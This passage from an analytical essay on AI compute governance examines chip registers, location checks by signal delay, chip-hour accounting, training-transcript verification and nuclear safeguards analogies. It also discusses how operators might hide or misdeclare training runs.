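*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) goes further and calls an audit built on self-reported logs "a narrative, not evidence". This is too strong, because in the case of the press email, the agent's own entry helped contradict the firm's claim. A signed log with fingerprints held elsewhere also forces an operator to decide what to leave out before it knows what an investigator will find in other records. So a signed log can help refute a claim and makes lying riskier, but it can't support a claim that nothing else happened.

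### What stays open when nothing is missing

If a register had every entry it should and every entry were true, a verifier could settle the March claim, since P-7 is a rule about recipients, fingerprints and times. Many other questions a regulator might ask would remain open.

A complete record can't establish intent. The records of the press email don't show whether Alvarez wanted a journalist to have the file, clicked by mistake, or was tricked. They also don't establish who is legally responsible. The recorder built by Bindschaedler and colleagues has a field called "intent", but it holds only the tool call that the model proposed. They left out the model's written reasoning, partly because it varies between models and partly because model providers may forbid logging it.

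The records also can't show what an approver understood. A grant proves that someone signed in as Alvarez approved a certain attachment for a certain recipient, but not that Alvarez opened the attachment. Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to understand the systems' limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Zhao points out that a log of confirmations is evidence of neither. Requiring a separate approval for every email might make this worse, because a person who clicks "approve" a hundred times a day may well stop reading. Zhao therefore accepts batch approvals, which a verifier can still check.

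Rules that depend on meaning are also hard to check. Suppose a policy forbids the agent to disclose identifying information. A verifier who has only the fingerprints of attachments can't apply this rule. One who has the full text must still decide whether, say, "the surgeon who runs the Tuesday clinic" identifies somebody, and two careful readers could disagree. Similarly, if a developer claims that a model was "deployed only with its safeguards on", a complete record could show that a filter ran on every request, but not that the filter blocked everything it should have.

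A record of a safety test has limits too. Zhao gives the example of a benchmark for methods that flag AI agents whose permissions exceed what their tasks require. One set of rules scored 0.654 overall, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. But its scores on the six sources of test data ranged from 0.411 to 0.961, and on two of them it did slightly worse than flagging every agent. On another source, a method that looked only at the order of the declarations got a perfect score, which suggests that the result there reflected how the data was assembled. An operator could record these results accurately and still not know how the rules would perform in a new deployment. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluating AI models is at an early stage, so important properties of a model may be impossible to verify even when everyone agrees which model the evaluators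 tested.

### Why a FLOP total is a weak measure of capability

Most compute laws avoid the problem of measuring capability by using a FLOP total, which a verifier can at least check. Scher and Thiergart use a limit on training compute as their example partly because researchers understand AI safety too poorly to write a better rule. They say only that the size of a training run is "sometimes a proxy" for risk.

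Compute becomes a worse proxy for capability over time because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less of it. They improve their models' design, their training methods and especially their data. Researchers disagree widely about how fast this happens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study which found that the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of roughly 2 to 6 each year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess for training compute is a factor of 10 a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the training compute that later models need to match an earlier model's capability falls. It gives a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on the averaging method, and forecasts about 20 for the following year.

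The newest estimate, a factor of about 2.5, is much lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reaches it by combining four measurements. The main one is of the compute needed to run a model rather than to train it, so it is weaker evidence about training thresholds.

The last column of the table shows how long it takes, at each rate, for a given capability to need only a tenth as much compute.

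| Source | Yearly reduction in compute | Time to a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2–6× | 1.3 to 3.3 years |
| Tadepalli (mainly running models) | 2.5× (range 1.5–7.5×) | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI | 10× (80% interval 2–50×) | 1 year |
| MIRI | 20× (80% interval 2–200×) | 9 months |

The American and EU thresholds also differ by a factor of ten. If Ho is right, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in a year and 10^24 a year later. An operator with a perfect register could then truthfully show that it had trained nothing above 10^26 FLOP, yet own a model as capable as those legislators had in mind when they chose that threshold.

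None of these rates deserves much confidence, because developers often don't disclose their training compute and benchmarks go out of date before anyone can measure a long trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models directly and found yearly reductions from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×, but describes this method as quite unreliable.

Algorithmic efficiency may not improve at a single rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that efficiency gains depend on the size of the training run. An earlier study had put the ten-year gain at 22,000×, but it could be as little as 20× for very small runs of about 10^16 FLOP. If this pattern holds at larger scales, small hidden clusters benefit less from new methods than the headline rates suggest. This is uncertain because, as Epoch AI notes, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the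 paper extrapolates to 10^23.

The problem also appears when individual models are compared. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on further training a smaller model.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can have a bigger effect. In *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), a distilled model with 8 billion parameters scored 86% on a mathematics test, while a model with 235 billion parameters scored 85.7%, supposedly with nearly 60,000 times as much training compute. That ratio is plausible only if it excludes the compute used to train the larger "teacher" model and to train the small model before distillation. A register would need a rule for which compute to count, because the same model's FLOP total could be tiny or very large depending on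 the choice. Ansari mentions other ways to stay under a training threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller existing model and reusing parts of other models.

Ansari still thinks thresholds are useful as a first screen, and this seems right. A training run of 10^26 FLOP is very expensive, and a regulator with limited staff has good reason to look at it before smaller ones. But Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that a regulator has to keep lowering the threshold to keep catching the same capabilities. Each reduction brings smaller clusters into the register, and there are many more of those to find and inspect. Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

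## How could anyone know that every AI chip is registered?

Lowering a threshold brings more clusters under the rules only if the authority can find them. Compute accounting covers only known chips, so the keeper of a register also needs an inventory of chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) distinguish between tracking new chips as they leave the factory and the much harder task of finding the millions that companies sold before anyone kept a central record.

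### From the factory to the scrapyard

The inventory would start with a count of the chips each factory makes. Scher and Thiergart say that fewer than 20 factories make cutting-edge AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory used in these chips. Inspectors could check a factory's count against these firms' sales to it. If a factory reported 100,000 finished chips but had bought memory for 120,000, it would have to explain the difference. An undeclared factory would escape this check, but Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could build one in secret today, because a plant for frontier chips is too large and complex.

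Each chip also needs an identity that is hard to copy. A printed serial number is enough for honest owners, but a smuggler could put the same number on a worthless board and show that to inspectors. A secret key stored inside the chip is better, because the chip can use it to prove its identity. Nvidia's H100 already contains such a key. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) also mentions identities based on tiny physical irregularities unique to each chip, though these need more research.

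Every sale or move then requires a new entry. It makes sense for both buyer and seller to confirm it, since a seller could otherwise claim to have passed on chips it kept. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes this kind of "chain of custody" among the tools for a global pause on large training runs.

The keeper can use these records to compare the number of chips made with the number registered. Suppose the factories made a million chips in a year, and the register lists 930,000 as installed, 40,000 in storage or transit and 20,000 scrapped. Ten thousand chips are missing. The comparison doesn't show where they went, and it works only if the entries are true. Reports of scrapped chips are a weak point, which is why MIRI's draft treaty requires certified destruction.

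Inspectors test the register's entries by visiting data centres and looking for a random sample of the chips listed there. If the register lists 10,000 chips in a hall and 100 are missing, checking 300 at random has about a 95% chance of revealing at least one missing chip. To find unlisted chips, inspectors pick racks in the hall and look up the chips they find there in the register.

Someone could still move chips out after one inspection and return them before the next. Scher and Thiergart would therefore add security cameras and perimeter controls where necessary. Tamper-evident seals can show that someone has interfered with a chip, but they don't prevent it. Moving chips into a few large facilities would make these measures cheaper, and companies could still own and use their chips. Ansari rates physical inspection as possible now, although it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous.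 The political condition is harder to meet, because states would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

A remote location check needs fewer visits. It relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light, and it works as follows:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the result.
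3. The landmark checks the signature against the public key that the register holds for that chip. A match shows that whoever answered has the chip's private key.
4. The landmark multiplies half the elapsed time by the speed of light. The chip can't be further away than the resulting distance.
5. Other landmarks repeat the exchange, and the chip must be somewhere inside all of their circles.

If a chip responds to a landmark in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it is at most 300 km away. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 km away, would need at least 30 milliseconds. The 300 km circle also covers parts of Malaysia and Indonesia, so the check identifies only a region. A quick response is good evidence that the chip is close by, because nothing can make a chip seem nearer than it is. A slow response might only mean that the network was congested.

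All this depends on the private key staying in the chip. Suppose the chip is in Beijing and an accomplice in Singapore receives the landmark's number. Without the key, the accomplice has to forward the number to Beijing and wait for the answer, and the delay reveals that the chip isn't nearby. With a copy of the key, a computer in Singapore could answer for the chip within 2 milliseconds.

Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips protect their keys well enough against the most capable states, which could take the chips apart. They expect more secure chips to take at least two more years to develop. A secure processor fitted beside an existing chip, with a tamper-proof enclosure around both, might take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and install. But technicians can fit it only to chips that have already been located.

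Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that the simpler, software-based system would need several dozen landmarks and cost less than $1 million over several years. Ansari thinks this version is feasible in the near term but that a strongly tamper-resistant one still requires research. The software-based version could be quite useful against commercial smugglers even if a treaty between rival states couldn't depend on it.

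### Where American law and Nvidia stand

The United States was close to requiring some form of tracking at the end of 2026, but only for chips that go abroad. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). That version did not require companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off, and it let the Commerce Department waive some of the rules.

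Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), relaying reporting by MIT Technology Review, says the bill permits several methods: inspections, sworn statements by companies, and signals that a chip sends when it goes online. These differ greatly as evidence, since a sworn statement is only another declaration. Infobae also reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found that the signals are the cheapest option. They would show where a chip is, but the bill provides no way to switch off a chip found in the wrong place.

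Owners may also be able to predict and prepare for the inspections, because the committee's text allows "periodic" audits, as Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound. Nuclear inspectors deal with the same problem by arriving at short notice. The text also gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

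Whether tracking is technically possible has been disputed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

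Nvidia had already announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. Customers use this software to monitor their chips across data centres, and it can indicate which country a chip is in. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) notes that Nvidia would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling. In early December 2026, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that Nvidia had announced it would require "neocloud" customers (firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US to use the software, which could then supply locations for US government audits.

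By then, congressional leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill. The bill still had to pass, though Congress has passed one every year for half a century. Under the act, the Commerce Department would have to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. This would help a register but wouldn't create one, and it would leave out chips that stay in the United States, where many of the largest developers train their models.

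### How many chips are missing?

Koopmanschap and Barten give the only estimate here with a clear method. They start from Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and subtract the 15.7 million that Epoch AI could trace to an owner. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. This last step is a judgement, so the million is only an order of magnitude. Some of those chips may also belong legally to small firms whose ownership isn't publicly known, so the figure is not an estimate of smuggling.

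Figures for smuggling come mostly from investigations. The largest concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company under criminal investigation in the United States. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) cites a Reuters report that a Megaspeed executive helped at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips reach Chinese companies. Nobody has confirmed this figure, and Megaspeed says it complies with export law. El Español also describes an arrest in October 2026 over servers worth more than $300 million. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, Senator Mike Rounds's office says reports have identified at least eight smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported that the Justice Department charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle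 chips worth billions of dollars.

The table converts some of these sums into chips at about $31,000 each, the price of an H100 in 2025. The conversion is rough, since servers contain more than chips and newer chips cost more. The cases may also overlap, so the rows shouldn't be added together.

| Figure | Basis | Approximate number of chips | Share of 20.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips unaccounted for (Koopmanschap and Barten) | Production minus chips with traceable owners | 1,000,000 | 5% |
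| $7.5 billion linked to Megaspeed (El Español) | Unconfirmed press report | 240,000 | 1.2% |
| Eight networks, at least $800 million in total (Mangalorean) | Statement by a senator's office | 26,000 | 0.13% |
| One arrest, $300 million (El Español) | Criminal accusation | 10,000 | 0.05% |

Investigations find only part of what smugglers move, so the figures in the lower rows are probably minimums if the allegations are true. The figure in the first row is more like a loose maximum for what a hidden operator could have gathered. According to Infobae, Nvidia has called the known diversion insignificant compared with China's existing computing capacity, but that comparison doesn't show how complete a register would be.

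A 5% gap is very large for a register. A training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 13,000 H100s running at full speed for three months. That is one in every 1,500 of the world's frontier chips, if each is roughly equal to an H100. Even if a real run needs three times as many, the register would have to account for all but one chip in 500 before its total alone could rule out such a run. A 5% gap is about a million chips, enough for dozens of runs. Most of the missing chips probably belong to many separate owners who couldn't combine them, but the verifier would need evidence from outside the register to confirm this.

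The gap should become less important if every new chip enters the register at the factory, because old chips wear out and become a smaller share of the total as production grows. But old chips would be the main problem for the first few years of an agreement.

### Searching for buildings

A verifier can also look for undeclared data centres. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts day and night, and almost all of that power turns into heat. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that such a site needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a fairly small building, so satellites can usually spot it. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 chips shows nothing distinctive in satellite images.

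The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. It comes from one study, in which a classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample but missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better, but warn that nobody can rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if its owner is actively hiding it.

Electricity records can reveal a steady load, but smelters, cryptocurrency mines and large hospitals have steady loads too. Ansari notes that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study has measured how often this method raises false alarms. Infrared images can reveal heat from an undeclared site. Satellites can photograph a country without its permission, but electricity records require the cooperation of its power companies, which a state hiding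 a data centre could refuse.

Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking chips instead of relying on such searches. A site with 5,000 H100s uses about as much power as 5,500 American homes, which is too little to stand out, and several such sites might work together. Most data centres have nothing to do with AI, and some run classified government networks, so inspecting all of them would waste effort and cause political trouble. The rules are about the chips themselves, which come from a handful of factories.

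This argument is strong for new chips, but tracking from the factory can't reveal a chip that left it years ago. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity is the part of verification most likely to fail, and that if it fails, the authority monitors only the chips operators choose to show. Scher and Thiergart don't really dispute this. They recommend using both methods, and think watching data centres may be enough for a government regulating its own companies. It seems sensible to track new chips from the factory and use searches, sales records and informants to find the old ones, at least until most of those are obsolete.

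### Small sites

Rahman (2026) argues in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that training spread over many small sites weakens any register that lists only clusters above a size threshold, because each site may fall below it.

One response is to lower the threshold, but MIRI's proposed limit of 16 chips is already very low. Scher and Thiergart warn that monitoring could threaten privacy if it had to include consumer hardware.

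Rahman, who works at MIRI, would keep the 16-chip limit and add a second one for memory. Existing and proposed thresholds are based only on how fast a cluster computes, but its memory determines how large a model it can hold. Owners would have to register any cluster that computes faster than 16 H100s or has more than their combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Most research workstations and ordinary AI servers would stay below both limits. In Rahman's simulation, this rule raises the cost of an illicit run of 10^25 FLOP by roughly half and forces the operator to use about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. Those numbers are uncertain because the simulation extrapolates well beyond the largest published experiments.

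More sites also mean more purchases, leases and staff, all of which leave traces. Investigators could audit a company that they suspect of buying chips in small batches, much as they pursue people who split up bank deposits to avoid reporting rules. A register of individual chips would also help, because companies could not avoid it by keeping each cluster below a minimum size. If the chips also reported their locations, it would be a warning sign if many stopped reporting at once.

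Rahman thinks whistleblowers would be especially useful, since a scattered operation needs many people to install and maintain the machines. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate passed in May 2026 and sent to the House, would give people who report illegal chip exports 10 to 30% of the fines collected. According to Mangalorean's report, the bill would also forbid employers to retaliate and require credible tips to be investigated within 60 days. The bill covers only smuggling, but Rahman wants a similar programme for unauthorised training runs. That would give a technician at an unregistered site a reason to come forward even if every chip there had been bought legally.

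These measures work better against companies than against states. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against companies but weak against states, because one country's programme can't easily reach or protect an insider in another. A register with location checks works somewhat better against states than whistleblower programmes do, and so do short-notice inspections. The United States and Russia used such inspections on each other's nuclear sites up to 18 times a year. Finding even one undeclared site could lead inspectors to the others.

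## Can declared chip-hours rule out a hidden training run?

Once a verifier has found every chip at an operator's sites, it knows how much the operator could have computed, but not what it did compute. Compute accounting tries to rule out a forbidden run by elimination:

1. Count the chips, leaving out any that couldn't join a large run because they were unplugged or had only slow connections to other chips.
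2. Multiply by the number of hours in the period.
3. Subtract the chip-hours spent on declared work that the verifier has checked.
4. Subtract the chip-hours when chips were idle. Idle chips leave no output to examine, so this step needs sensors, such as the measurements of electric current that Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used to check declared work.
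5. Convert the remainder into FLOP and ask whether a forbidden run would fit into it.

An operator with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second (40% of an H100's rated speed), has 876 million chip-hours a year, enough for about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. If 1% of that time is unexplained, the operator could have used it for a run of 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold. A hidden run of 10^26 FLOP would need 69 million chip-hours, or about 8% of the total.

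The share that a hidden run needs depends heavily on how many chips the operator has:

| Operator's chips | Chip-hours in a year | Share needed for 10^25 FLOP | Share needed for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88 million | 7.9% | 79% |
| 100,000 | 876 million | 0.8% | 7.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 8.8 billion | 0.08% | 0.8% |

An operator that can account for 95% of the time on its 100,000 chips in a given year could therefore support the claim "We trained no model above 10^26 FLOP", but only for runs that started and finished within that year. A run that took 4% of the chip-hours in each of two years would reach 10^26 FLOP and pass both annual checks, so the verifier has to add up the unaccounted chip-hours from consecutive periods.

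### How much work fits into a chip-hour?

Chips and hours can be counted fairly exactly, but converting them into FLOP is imprecise because a chip's useful speed depends on the job and on how well engineers have written the code. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation, the share of a chip's rated speed that goes into useful work, ranges from below 1% to around 90%. Developers commonly reach about 50% in training.

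This matters most for the declared work. Suppose the operator in the example declares permitted jobs totalling 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the verifier confirms that figure. At 40% utilisation the jobs take 347 million chip-hours, but at 50% they take only 278 million. An operator that reaches 50% and reports 40% has 69 million spare chip-hours, enough for the forbidden run. It would have misreported only the hours, not its models, data or FLOP.

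Baker and colleagues suggest assuming that declared work ran about as efficiently as possible:

credited chip-hours = declared FLOP ÷ (rated FLOP per hour × best achievable utilisation)

The operator then gets credit for 278 million chip-hours, whatever it reports. This closes the loophole, but it leaves an honest operator whose engineers reached only 40% with 69 million chip-hours it can't explain. The verifier could help such an operator speed up its code, perhaps for a fee, since faster code would save the operator money. The verifier would then be giving technology to a company or state that may be a rival, though the fee would partly make up for this. Baker and colleagues also describe two methods that use physical measurements. One estimates the number of operations directly, and the other checks whether the pattern of a chip's activity matches the declared job.

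Repeated work complicates the sum further. Training produces intermediate results that the chip will need again, but storing them takes up scarce memory, so developers often have the chip discard and recompute them. Scher and Thiergart describe an operator that declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips actually performed 1.5 × 10^25. Both numbers are correct, because the first counts each operation once and the second includes the repeats. If the verifier measures what the chips did and compares it with the smaller number, a third of the work seems undeclared. The operator can attribute the gap to repeated operations, but it could do the same if it were hiding something. The register therefore has to specify which count an entry uses, and the verifier has to limit how much repetition it will accept.

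A dishonest operator could also declare work it never did. It might enter one job twice under different names, pad its code with operations that the chips never carry out, or declare inference by a large model after producing the same answers with less computation. Baker and colleagues would look for near-identical entries and require them to be rare. For suspicious inference, they would ask for the model's intermediate values, which are harder to fake than its answers. They think padded code is the hardest of the three to catch.

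### A list of workloads or a full transcript?

Scher and Thiergart describe two registers that could supply the entries for this sum. The simpler one is a low-detail list of each workload's type, model, project and size, which operators could start keeping within a year. A verifier can use the list to tell whether the operator's account adds up and which workloads to ask about.

A verifier can't tell from the register alone whether its entries are true. Besides passing off training as inference, an operator could divide one large run into twenty entries that each look harmless. Scher and Thiergart think an operator could probably deceive a verifier this way even if the verifier also had general measurements of chip activity.

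The other register holds full training transcripts, which include the data, settings, saved weights and random seeds (the numbers that fix every "random" choice in a run). With these, a verifier can repeat parts of the run and check whether the results match what the operator reported. The verifier can also check almost any other property of the run, such as the model's design or whether the training data contained code for cyberattacks, but each transcript covers only its own run.

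To protect the developer's secrets, the verifier would repeat the work in a data centre that both parties trust, and learn only whether the result matched. Scher and Thiergart estimate that operators could start keeping transcripts within a year, but that the trusted data centre might take one to six years. Harack and colleagues similarly rate rules about computation in data centres as unverifiable today, but probably verifiable after five years of serious effort.

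### Shavit's snapshots

A transcript is still a file that the operator writes. Shavit's scheme connects it to what happened on the chips. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip in a training run holds a piece of the weights, and that piece changes with every step. The chip's built-in software takes snapshots of the piece and stores their fingerprints. It takes them at random times because an operator that knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each one.

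Inspectors then pick chips at random from the directory of owners. They check each chip's serial number, look for physical tampering and read the stored fingerprints. For every fingerprint, the operator must produce a transcript of a run that leads to those weights. A piece of the weights contains millions or billions of values, which follow almost entirely from the data and settings, so the operator can't easily match a false transcript to them. The operator needs transcripts for small runs too, because inspectors can't tell the size of a run from one piece.

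Inspectors don't have to visit many chips. Shavit assumes an average of one snapshot every ten days and wants a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. For 100,000 H100s and a limit of 10^26 FLOP, his formula gives about 76 inspections a year. A limit of 10^25 FLOP would take ten times as many. This guarantee covers only runs that reach twice the limit, because a snapshot taken during the first 10^26 FLOP of a run would look the same if the operator had stopped there. To cover runs that only just exceed the legal limit, the verifier can set its working limit at half the legal one.

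Shavit also estimated the staff needed to find a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world. Assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he calculated that this would take about 232,000 inspections a year, or 232 inspectors if each checked a thousand chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. Shavit's estimate is still reasonable because the number of inspections depends on the chips' combined speed. If the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI counts are each about as fast as an H100, their combined speed is roughly two-thirds of what Shavit assumed.

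The hardware is a bigger obstacle. Many chips already sold lack the security features that the scheme requires, and it may not be possible to add them. The built-in software also cannot easily tell whether a chip is training a model or doing other work, such as simulating the climate. Until someone solves this problem, Shavit would exempt some chips from logging, and the guarantee would cover only the rest. But the exempted chips' time would add to the unexplained remainder. In the example above, exempting 8% of the chips would leave room for a run of 10^26 FLOP unless the verifier had another way to check them.

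### Checking by re-running

Repeating a whole training run would take as much compute as the original, and it would prove little if the random seeds were missing. *SciCheck* (2026) points out that two runs of the same procedure from different random starting weights produce different but equally valid models, so there is no single correct result to compare with.

Verifiers would repeat short stretches of the training run. Shavit takes the basic method from earlier research on "proof of learning", which lets a developer show that it trained a particular model. The verifier picks two neighbouring saved states of the model, loads the earlier one in a trusted data centre, trains it on the recorded data for the recorded number of steps, and measures how far the result is from the later state. If the distance is small enough, that stretch passes.

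A verifier needs few of these checks to find a large lie, according to the sampling formula for false records. If the operator had disguised a run of 10^26 FLOP as other work, about 8% of the chip-hours it declared would be false. A verifier who checked the work behind 36 randomly chosen chip-hours would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false one, as long as a check on false work always exposes it. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, the verifier would need about 370 checks for the same chance.

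Whether a check exposes false work depends on how large a difference the verifier tolerates, and some difference is normal because computers round. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. But if it adds the two 4s first, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between runs and between types of chip. *Hawkeye* (2026) lists other causes in Nvidia's chips, including rounding rules that aren't publicly specified. Over a long run, the differences can build up until the final weights differ noticeably, even though all the work was honest.

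One remedy is to remove the variation. Baker and colleagues believe that verifiers could repeat inference exactly if developers recorded the random seeds, kept the same requests grouped together, and used whole-number arithmetic, which doesn't depend on the order of addition. Training is harder to repeat exactly. Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model on fully deterministic machines, so it is possible at scale, but *TAO* (2025) notes that forcing exact repetition on ordinary AI chips reduces speed and takes engineering effort.

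The alternative is to set a tolerance, and recent research has made this more precise. *TAO* sets a separate tolerance for each mathematical operation, based on theoretical limits on rounding error and the errors its researchers measured in practice. If two parties disagree about a result, the procedure narrows the dispute to a single operation, which takes little computation to check.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) found that the errors in its training tests stayed within an acceptable tolerance but grew with the length of the repeated stretch, which favours many short checks over a few long ones. For inference, the errors with bfloat16, a compact 16-bit format, were too large for a meaningful check, and an attacker could hide changes within the tolerance. A 32-bit format reduced the errors by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but it takes more memory and computing time, so developers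 who used it for better verification would have slower models.

A fixed tolerance lets an operator cheat slightly at every step. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), which concerns training with mathematical guarantees of privacy, addresses this by keeping a running total of discrepancies. A secure processor recomputes selected steps, adds every discrepancy to the total, including those within the tolerance, and stops the process when the total exceeds a set budget. Honest runs use only a small part of the budget, while an operator that keeps cheating just below the tolerance soon uses it up.

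### Could an operator fake the transcript?

Re-running shows that the declared program produces the declared result, but not that the operator originally ran that program. Baker and colleagues describe "training" code that doesn't learn from the data and instead overwrites the weights with values hidden in it. Re-running any segment of this code would reproduce the declared result exactly. An operator could also join pieces of different runs into one transcript. The only false steps would be at the joins, and a random sample would probably miss them.

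The verifier has several defences against fakes. It can require every run to start from weights that a known random generator produced from a short seed, which stops an operator from presenting one long run as many short ones. It can require a random data order, since some fakes depend on a carefully arranged one. It can test whether each saved model has memorised the data it was supposedly just trained on. It can also run a test that takes little compute on every stretch of training, not just a sample, to look for sudden jumps in the weights where someone might have joined two runs. Compute accounting helps too, because making a convincing fake may take a lot of compute, which the operator would have to hide.

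None of this is proof. Researchers have found ways to fool the original proof-of-learning check, and Baker and colleagues describe the newer defences as rules of thumb with only limited testing. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, is especially hard to verify because the data doesn't exist until the run produces it, so the operator can't commit to it in advance or put it in a random order. This is a serious gap because developers now rely on reinforcement learning for much of a frontier model's skill.

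An operator must submit its transcripts before it knows which tests the verifier will run, and the verifier can keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does. A state with a fake transcript that passes every published test might therefore still decide not to submit it.

### What nuclear inspectors do with missing material

Nuclear inspectors have used a similar sum for decades. Under the main treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, states declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is. IAEA inspectors then check those accounts with measurements, cameras and visits, as described by Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. For each part of a plant they calculate a material balance:

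material unaccounted for = (starting stock + additions − removals) − final measured stock

Suppose a storage site starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships out 250 kg. It should then contain 550 kg. If inspectors measure 546 kg, 4 kg is unaccounted for. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly the amount needed for one bomb.

The 4 kg doesn't have to mean theft, because plutonium sticks to pipes and ends up in waste, and every measurement has some error. At a small site the error is much less than a bomb's worth, but a large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, can handle 8,000 kg a year. An error of 1% is 80 kg, or ten bombs' worth, and a loss would have to be about three times that before the annual balance could reliably distinguish it from error. In 2003 Japan acknowledged that 206 kg was unaccounted for after 25 years of work at its Tokai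 plant, a figure it later recalculated as 59 kg. No one showed that any plutonium had been stolen, but the accounts alone couldn't rule it out.

Compute accounting has the same weakness. A bomb's design or a legal threshold sets the amount that matters, while the accounting error grows with the size of the operation. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, an unexplained 1% of chip-hours is harmless at 10,000 chips but enough for a forbidden run at a million. At large plants, the IAEA calculates balances more often and adds cameras and seals so that it doesn't depend on the balance alone. A compute verifier would need to do much the same.

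### North Korea's declaration of 1992

In May 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration of nuclear material. The country reported that in a single experiment in 1990 it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods at its Yongbyon site. The quantity was tiny and the account was plausible.

Inspectors took samples of North Korea's plutonium and waste, and wiped surfaces in the laboratory to collect dust. Separated plutonium slowly produces americium, so the amount of americium shows how long ago the separation took place. The samples pointed to several separations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium also didn't match the waste supposedly from the same experiment, which meant that North Korea had left some plutonium, some waste, or both out of its declaration.

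The samples contradicted the declaration, but they didn't show whether the missing amount was grams or kilograms. To find out, the IAEA asked in February 1993 to inspect two sites that it suspected, partly from American satellite images, of holding undeclared waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In April the IAEA's board reported the country to the UN Security Council for breaking its inspection agreement.

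Weight snapshots could serve the same purpose as the americium measurements in North Korea. A fingerprint that matches no transcript would show that the operator's account is false, but not what the missing run was for or how large it became. The verifier would then need a right to demand more access and a plan in case the operator refuses. As in North Korea, a refusal might be the clearest evidence the verifier gets.

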